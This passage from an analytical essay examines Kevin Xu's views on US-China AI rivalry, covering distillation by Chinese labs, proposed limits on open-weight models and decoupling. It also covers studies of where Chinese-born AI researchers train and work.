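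Even so, Lambert didn't expect the effect to be large. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference to its next model. The other two labs may have collected enough to improve their post-training, but he didn't consider distillation crucial even for them. The best models now depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace that practice. He thought restricting chip sales would matter far more.

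Xu advises anyone committed to keeping China behind in the "race" to AGI to expect little from anti-distillation policy. But the value of a temporary setback depends on how soon powerful AI arrives. If Anthropic was right that it could arrive by 2027, a one-year setback might be all America needed.

The Trump administration has weighed sanctions against Chinese labs accused of stealing American research through distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A July episode of the Trivium China podcast discussed how Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility amid alarm over Kimi K3, a cheap Chinese model that came close to the best American ones. Sanctions could at least punish a lab that keeps opening new accounts, which Anthropic can't do.

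Xu defends Anthropic's right to turn customers away, as a restaurant may, but he objects when people blame all of China for what three labs did. The title of an April 2026 House committee hearing, "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", is an example of the kind of language he objects to. Kyle Chan (2026) of Brookings, a witness at the hearing, testified that achieving AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

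Xu also suggested that allowing some distillation might help keep a competitor behind, because the student model can never be more capable than its teacher. But he immediately added that smart, hardworking students end up ahead of the teacher anyway. Lambert also disputes that a student model can't surpass its teacher. He recalls a time when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was ahead of its larger model, Opus, and attributes much of that lead to Sonnet learning from versions of Opus.

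Lambert had already relayed a better version of Xu's idea in Interconnects. The argument is that labs that depend on distillation never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead, so cutting off their access to it might eventually make them stronger. But Xu's own tour is evidence against this, because labs that use three-fifths of their chips for research are surely learning those techniques already.

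Lambert adds that people have the same debate about chips, where cutting China off also encourages it to make its own. Xu can still believe in chip controls while doubting the value of blocking distillation if he judges each limit by how quickly China could replace what America withholds. Advanced chipmaking machines would take a long time to replace, but labelled data probably wouldn't. Xu doesn't state this test, but it would explain both of his conclusions.

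### Restricting open source

In October 2023, two years before he gave up the word "race", Xu defended open source against possible restrictions from Washington. Some members of Congress wanted to restrict RISC-V, an open framework for designing chips, and the Commerce Department was reportedly considering limits on future open models like Llama. Xu said that restricting open source "cannot be done". He thought the attempt would help companies selling closed models, by removing free competitors, and politicians who wanted to look tough on China. It would also give China a reputation it hadn't yet earned, and perhaps a reason to concentrate its talent on AI. He still accepted that some limits on China had legitimate security grounds.

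When Xu and Lambert returned to the subject in June 2026, the government had just barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, and they feared it would restrict open models next. In the op-ed, they argued that America should respond to good Chinese models by supporting open source at home.

They are less convincing on security. They say openness makes models safer because more engineers can find and fix problems, although they think open models nearing the frontier are "worth monitoring". This is a good argument about bugs, which users want fixed. But some users will want a model that can help with a cyberattack, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Xu knew this in early 2025, when he told ChinaTalk that the makers of open software often don't know who is using it, and called that "both the beauty and curse" of open source. The op-ed doesn't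 mention this drawback.

By July the dispute had narrowed to which models are too dangerous to release. Axios reported that dozens of companies, including Google and OpenAI, had signed a letter asking Washington to leave open-weight models alone. Anthropic didn't sign, but Amodei wrote that it had never advocated a ban, and he called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Google and OpenAI make most of their AI money from closed models, so their signatures count against Xu's 2023 claim that such companies want Washington to suppress open ones. That month Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he expected the government to ban or indefinitely delay open-weight models above some level of capability.

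Lambert had also warned that Americans would have no immediate substitute if they lost access to Chinese open models. He thought it would take at least six months to build replacements that people would widely use, and that many researchers would meanwhile move to closed platforms or into other fields.

### Decoupling

All these limits add to decoupling, the separation of the two countries' technology markets, supply chains and research. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Fudan University scholar Cai Cuihong, describes US pressure on China that has only increased, from the blacklisting of Huawei in Trump's first term to reports in his second term that officials had considered banning Chinese models outright.

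Xu expects decoupling to shift the competition to other markets. On AI Proem, he said Chinese companies shut out of North America and western Europe could support themselves by selling cheap AI to customers Americans rarely think about, such as a city government in Malaysia or a hospital in Thailand. A few months later, on his tour, a lab told him it was doing business with a large chicken and egg farm in the Global South. Semafor reports that Chinese labs are increasingly winning customers around the world on price.

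American export controls affect these third countries too. Xu visited the United Arab Emirates in late 2025 and found it firmly on America's side in AI. It had already put up data centre buildings in the desert but needed Washington's permission to buy as many Nvidia chips as it wanted. The more America restricts who may buy its chips, the more room it leaves for Chinese suppliers.

Xu overstates how closed the two home markets are. American companies run Chinese open models, and Caixin Global's *China, US remain bound in AI race despite trade tensions, insiders say* (2025) describes plans by Squirrel Ai, a Chinese education company, to enter North America.

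But he was too hopeful about investment. On AI Proem he said that Chinese venture funds were starting to raise dollars again after five or six years of being unable to, and that "capital finds a way", like water flowing around rocks. News had just broken that Meta was buying Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, and Xu called the deal "very heartwarming" because economic sense seemed to have prevailed over geopolitics. The acquisition collapsed four months later, on the first day of his lab tour.

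Beijing may now impose limits of its own. Nusca (2026) reports in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* that China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and others to discuss keeping foreigners from using the country's most advanced models, including open ones. As of July, this was only a proposal. If Beijing goes ahead, the countries Xu calls swing voters will lose much of their bargaining power, because they will no longer be able to threaten to use the best Chinese models instead of American ones.

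## What does he say about where AI researchers train and work?

Xu has publicly said a good deal about researchers in Chinese labs but very little about Chinese-born researchers in American ones. His account of Chinese labs begins with DeepSeek, which he first treated as an exception.

### DeepSeek's young team

In his early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Xu described DeepSeek as more like a university research lab than a start-up. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for it out of his hedge fund, so nobody expected it to earn revenue. It charged for access to its models, but Xu guessed that this barely covered costs. He also doubted that the company had a sales team. As far as he could tell, everyone on the research team had studied at Chinese universities. Some had worked for foreign companies, but not for long.

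Jordan Schneider, who was interviewing Xu, supplied much of the detail on DeepSeek's hiring. He said the company had about 150 engineers, with no performance targets and no teams competing to build the same thing. He also quoted a headhunter who said DeepSeek wasn't interested in anyone with more than eight years' experience.

Xu argued that DeepSeek's approach to talent, which he said "minimizes politics and maximizes potential", suits research. Nobody knows how to build AGI, so a lab has to test many hunches, and progress slows if an engineer who has an idea in the middle of the night must wait two weeks for chips. DeepSeek has hardly any hierarchy, so engineers get chips almost at once. Young researchers also have no reputation to protect, so they are willing to try things that may well fail.

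Xu thought pride in open source helped DeepSeek recruit. For years Chinese engineers had mostly used Western open-source software, but around 2018 many began to want Western companies to use theirs. They answered foreign users' questions and fixed bugs at night, unpaid, because people tended to dismiss Chinese technology as copied, and a Silicon Valley firm can't easily dismiss code it relies on. Xu said many engineers would accept less money for this kind of work, and that bigger companies could probably outbid DeepSeek. Schneider replied that, according to press reports, DeepSeek paid the most, which is easier when hiring 25-year-olds. Xu then agreed that it paid well for unproven people, so pride may have mattered less than he first suggested.

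Xu contrasted AI research with chipmaking. The Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC hired Liang Mong-song, an engineer who had worked at the Taiwanese leader TSMC and then helped Samsung catch up with it. Xu said one or two such people are enough when a company is trying to do what another has already done, because they know how it works and their names attract staff and equipment. He thought experience counted for much less in AI because the labs were doing work nobody had done before and were only six to nine months ahead of one another.

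The contrast is too sharp. A lab that is behind spends much of its time reproducing the leader's work, and someone who helped do that work the first time would be very useful. Xu himself said later in the interview that, as he understood it, Xiaomi, the phone and car maker, had just hired a key author of DeepSeek's V3 paper to lead its AI division. That is more or less what SMIC did with Liang Mong-song.

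Xu also warned that most people should "pause before extrapolating" from DeepSeek to the rest of China. Other labs had to satisfy investors or parent companies, and start-ups hired well-known people to reassure their investors. Liang Wenfeng had also tried to raise venture capital, but no one would fund him.

Xu expected DeepSeek to keep its structure, independent of investors, for at least another year or two. But by spring 2026, according to Afra Wang in *Mandate of AI*, it had a $50 billion valuation and a new lead investor, a state-backed fund created to finance China's chip industry. DeepSeek's preference for young researchers from Chinese universities turned out to be common.

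### Interns with full access

Many of the core researchers Xu met on his 2026 lab tour were interns, mostly PhD students who stayed for a year or two. The labs treated them as full-time employees and gave them full access to data, compute and internal systems so they could run their own experiments. In Interconnected, he calls them the workhorses of China's leading labs. He says their average age was in the mid-twenties and most came from Chinese universities and had never studied abroad. He also says leading Western labs offer few internships and give interns little real work, a comparison he credits to Nathan Lambert, who was also on the trip.

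The labs gave the practical reason that the field was too new for professors, or people with long careers in related kinds of AI, to have much of an advantage. Xu had said the same about DeepSeek, but in early 2025 he had thought these labs, which compete with DeepSeek, needed famous names.

Professors lend students to labs because universities don't have enough compute for good students to test their ideas. The professor gets research that the university couldn't have paid for, and the lab lets the student publish it jointly. Xu's example is a paper by Moonshot and Tsinghua University on prefill, the step in which a model reads a prompt before it starts to answer.

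Xu thinks this exchange may give China a stronger homegrown supply of AI researchers in the long run, because universities find the talent and labs put it to use. His evidence comes from meetings that the labs arranged, presumably with people who were comfortable with foreigners, so we can't infer much about their colleagues from his remark that the interns could discuss technical subjects in English. But this selection should also have favoured people who had studied abroad. If most of the interns he met still hadn't, the share who hadn't may be even higher among their colleagues.

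China could lose its best AI researchers even if its overall supply grows. One founder told Wang on the same trip that "the best talents are still running away from China".

### Why they leave society to the government

Xu found few interns who thought much about what AI would do to society. Many Western researchers worry about it, and some argue in public or lobby lawmakers. He calls them "philosopher kings" and says China has no equivalent. The Chinese researchers agreed that AI should be safe, but thought it was the government's job to make sure of that.

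He considers youthful idealism and naivety as explanations, but prefers a political one. In a democracy, a researcher who cares about AI's effects can do something about them. An ordinary researcher in China has no comparable way to influence policy, so Xu asks why they would spend time and energy on the question. He also calls this division of roles Confucian in some ways, and says the researchers were too busy with other work.

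Wang reports that Lambert attributed the researchers' silence to humility and smaller egos, but she thinks the reason is political. In her account, the Chinese state decides what the future should look like, and AI companies are one of its instruments. She says questions about jobs, inequality and human meaning are for the state and the academic institutions it funds to address.

Xu and Wang both blame the system, but they disagree about what the researchers' silence means. Xu thinks the researchers are uninterested because interest would be pointless. Wang suspects some of the silence is caution in front of foreigners, as with their modest answers about AGI. If she is right, a visitor can't find out how many researchers are worried just by asking them.

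Access to power may not be the whole explanation, since Liang Wenfeng reportedly talked about chips when he met China's premier. But the leaked account of the meeting may be incomplete, and the premier was meeting people from several industries partly to hear how the government could help them.

Given the researchers' attitude, safety also depends on a government that may not be ready for it. In his account of the tour, Xu doesn't say whether Chinese agencies had settled the dispute over responsibility that he described to *Lawfare* in 2024.

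### Chinese-born researchers in America

*Tracking Global AI Talent Flow* (2024), which only paying subscribers can read, is the only title about talent flows in the archive of Interconnected, which goes back to February 2024. Xu's public remarks are more general. On AI Proem he said that engineers identify more with the code they build than with the country they were born in. That is hard to reconcile with the national pride he had described at DeepSeek, though he told ChinaTalk that the two were in tension but could be reconciled.

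He states his views on immigration mostly in Fourth of July posts. In Interconnected's *So What Is the American Dream*, he names immigration and the rule of law as the two foundations of American exceptionalism and supports a "thoughtfully open immigration system". He doesn't say how open it should be or who should get in.

He was gloomier in Interconnected's 2025 essay *A New Father's Reflections on the American Dream*. He had once hoped to become an ambassador or national security adviser, and had joked in private that he might have got further if his surname weren't spelled the mainland Chinese way. He cited Andy Kim, now a senator, who concluded that the State Department wouldn't trust him to work on North Korea because of his Korean heritage. Xu called America "rife with xenophobia", but he was writing about public service. He didn't say whether the same suspicion was driving AI researchers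 away.

American labs have a lot to lose if Chinese researchers leave. The first 11 researchers Mark Zuckerberg announced for Meta's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were all immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to a New York Times article by Metz and Tan, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. Chinese researchers told the newspaper that they often had trouble getting visas and were afraid to travel in case they weren't let back in. One of them, Yao Shunyu, wrote that he had left Anthropic for Google, another American company, partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat.

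Metz and Tan say fears that Chinese employees will steal secrets are "not unfounded", but their example is a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023. The hack is a reason to improve computer security, but it doesn't show that hiring Chinese researchers is dangerous.

### Who stays and who goes back

The best evidence on whether these researchers are leaving comes from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up on a sample of 675 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2019, one of the main AI conferences. Of these, 100 had taken their first degrees in China and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones, and three were elsewhere.

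Of the ten who moved to China, two founded companies, two took senior jobs at big technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot in 2023. One founder can matter more to a country's AI industry than dozens of ordinary researchers, so the count of ten may understate what America lost.

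The sample also can't show whether younger researchers are still coming to America, since everyone in it had arrived by 2019. For that question, Sheehan and Zhuang compare the conference's authors in 2019 and 2022. The share with first degrees from China rose from 29% to nearly half. The share working at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the share at American ones fell from 59% to 42%.

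The 2022 study doesn't report how many Chinese-origin authors had stayed in China, but these figures allow a rough estimate. In 2019, 37% of Chinese-origin authors worked at Chinese institutions, where they made up nearly all of the authors. If they still made up nearly all of the authors there in 2022, more than half of Chinese-origin authors were working in China by then.

Many of these researchers may have stayed in China for the work. Sheehan and Zhuang describe obstacles in America, including visa delays and espionage cases that later collapsed. They also cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt racially profiled by the US government. But they say researchers can now do leading work without leaving China. The interns Xu describes are a good example, since a PhD student in Beijing can spend two years inside a top lab. Easier visas would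 therefore remove only some of the reasons for staying.

A second test is where DeepSeek's own researchers trained and worked. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025) used a catalogue of research publications to trace the careers of the 223 researchers credited on the company's first five main papers. Nearly all had studied or trained in China, and more than half had never left. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors. It found affiliations for 271 of them, and 145 of those 271 (53.5%) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

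Xu was therefore right that DeepSeek drew mainly on Chinese universities, but he overstated this when he told ChinaTalk it did so "entirely". Eighty authors had an American affiliation on record, and 13 had spent at least five years in the United States, long enough for a doctorate. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten appear to have spent their whole careers in China, so this core team may have more foreign experience than the other authors.

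The 53.5% is uncertain because 85 authors have no known affiliation. Depending on where they have been, the true share could be from 41% to 65%. It may well be towards the higher end, since someone with no publication record is likely to be young, and Xu found that young researchers had mostly never left.

Hoover also reports that most of the DeepSeek authors who trained in the United States went home, and says America has a problem keeping the people it trains. This and Carnegie's finding can both be true, because Carnegie tracked how many people in America left, while Hoover looked at where people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers had been. Carnegie's figure is the better guide to how many go back, since someone who took a doctorate at Stanford and then spent ten years at Google would probably never appear in Hoover's sample. Even if nine in ten Chinese researchers stayed in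 America, most of the American-trained people at DeepSeek would still be returnees.

Hoover's other conclusion, that China now produces leading researchers who never pass through America, is much better supported. It also matches what Xu saw.

Xu doesn't discuss migration in his essay on co-opetition in Interconnected, and the concept only partly applies to it. Each country employs researchers the other has educated, much as its companies build on the other's models. But a company that shares a model still has it, whereas Google loses a researcher who leaves for Beijing. Competition for existing researchers is therefore closer to zero-sum than competition over open models, though either country can train more researchers. The Quincy Institute argues that restricting Chinese students, whose numbers at American universities peaked at 372,000 in 2019, could weaken America's talent supply more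 than China's.

According to a study Metz and Tan cite, Americans and Chinese have done more joint research since 2018 than people of any other two nationalities. That is partly because the two countries have so many researchers, and partly because of companies like Microsoft, which has long run labs in China.

Decoupling is more visible among younger researchers. Most of the researchers who had moved to America by 2019 are still there and know people in both countries, but most of Xu's interns never moved. The interns spend a lot of time on X and know what American labs are doing, but as they become senior, fewer people in Chinese AI will have studied or worked alongside Americans. The two sides would then depend more on published papers and open models to learn from each other.
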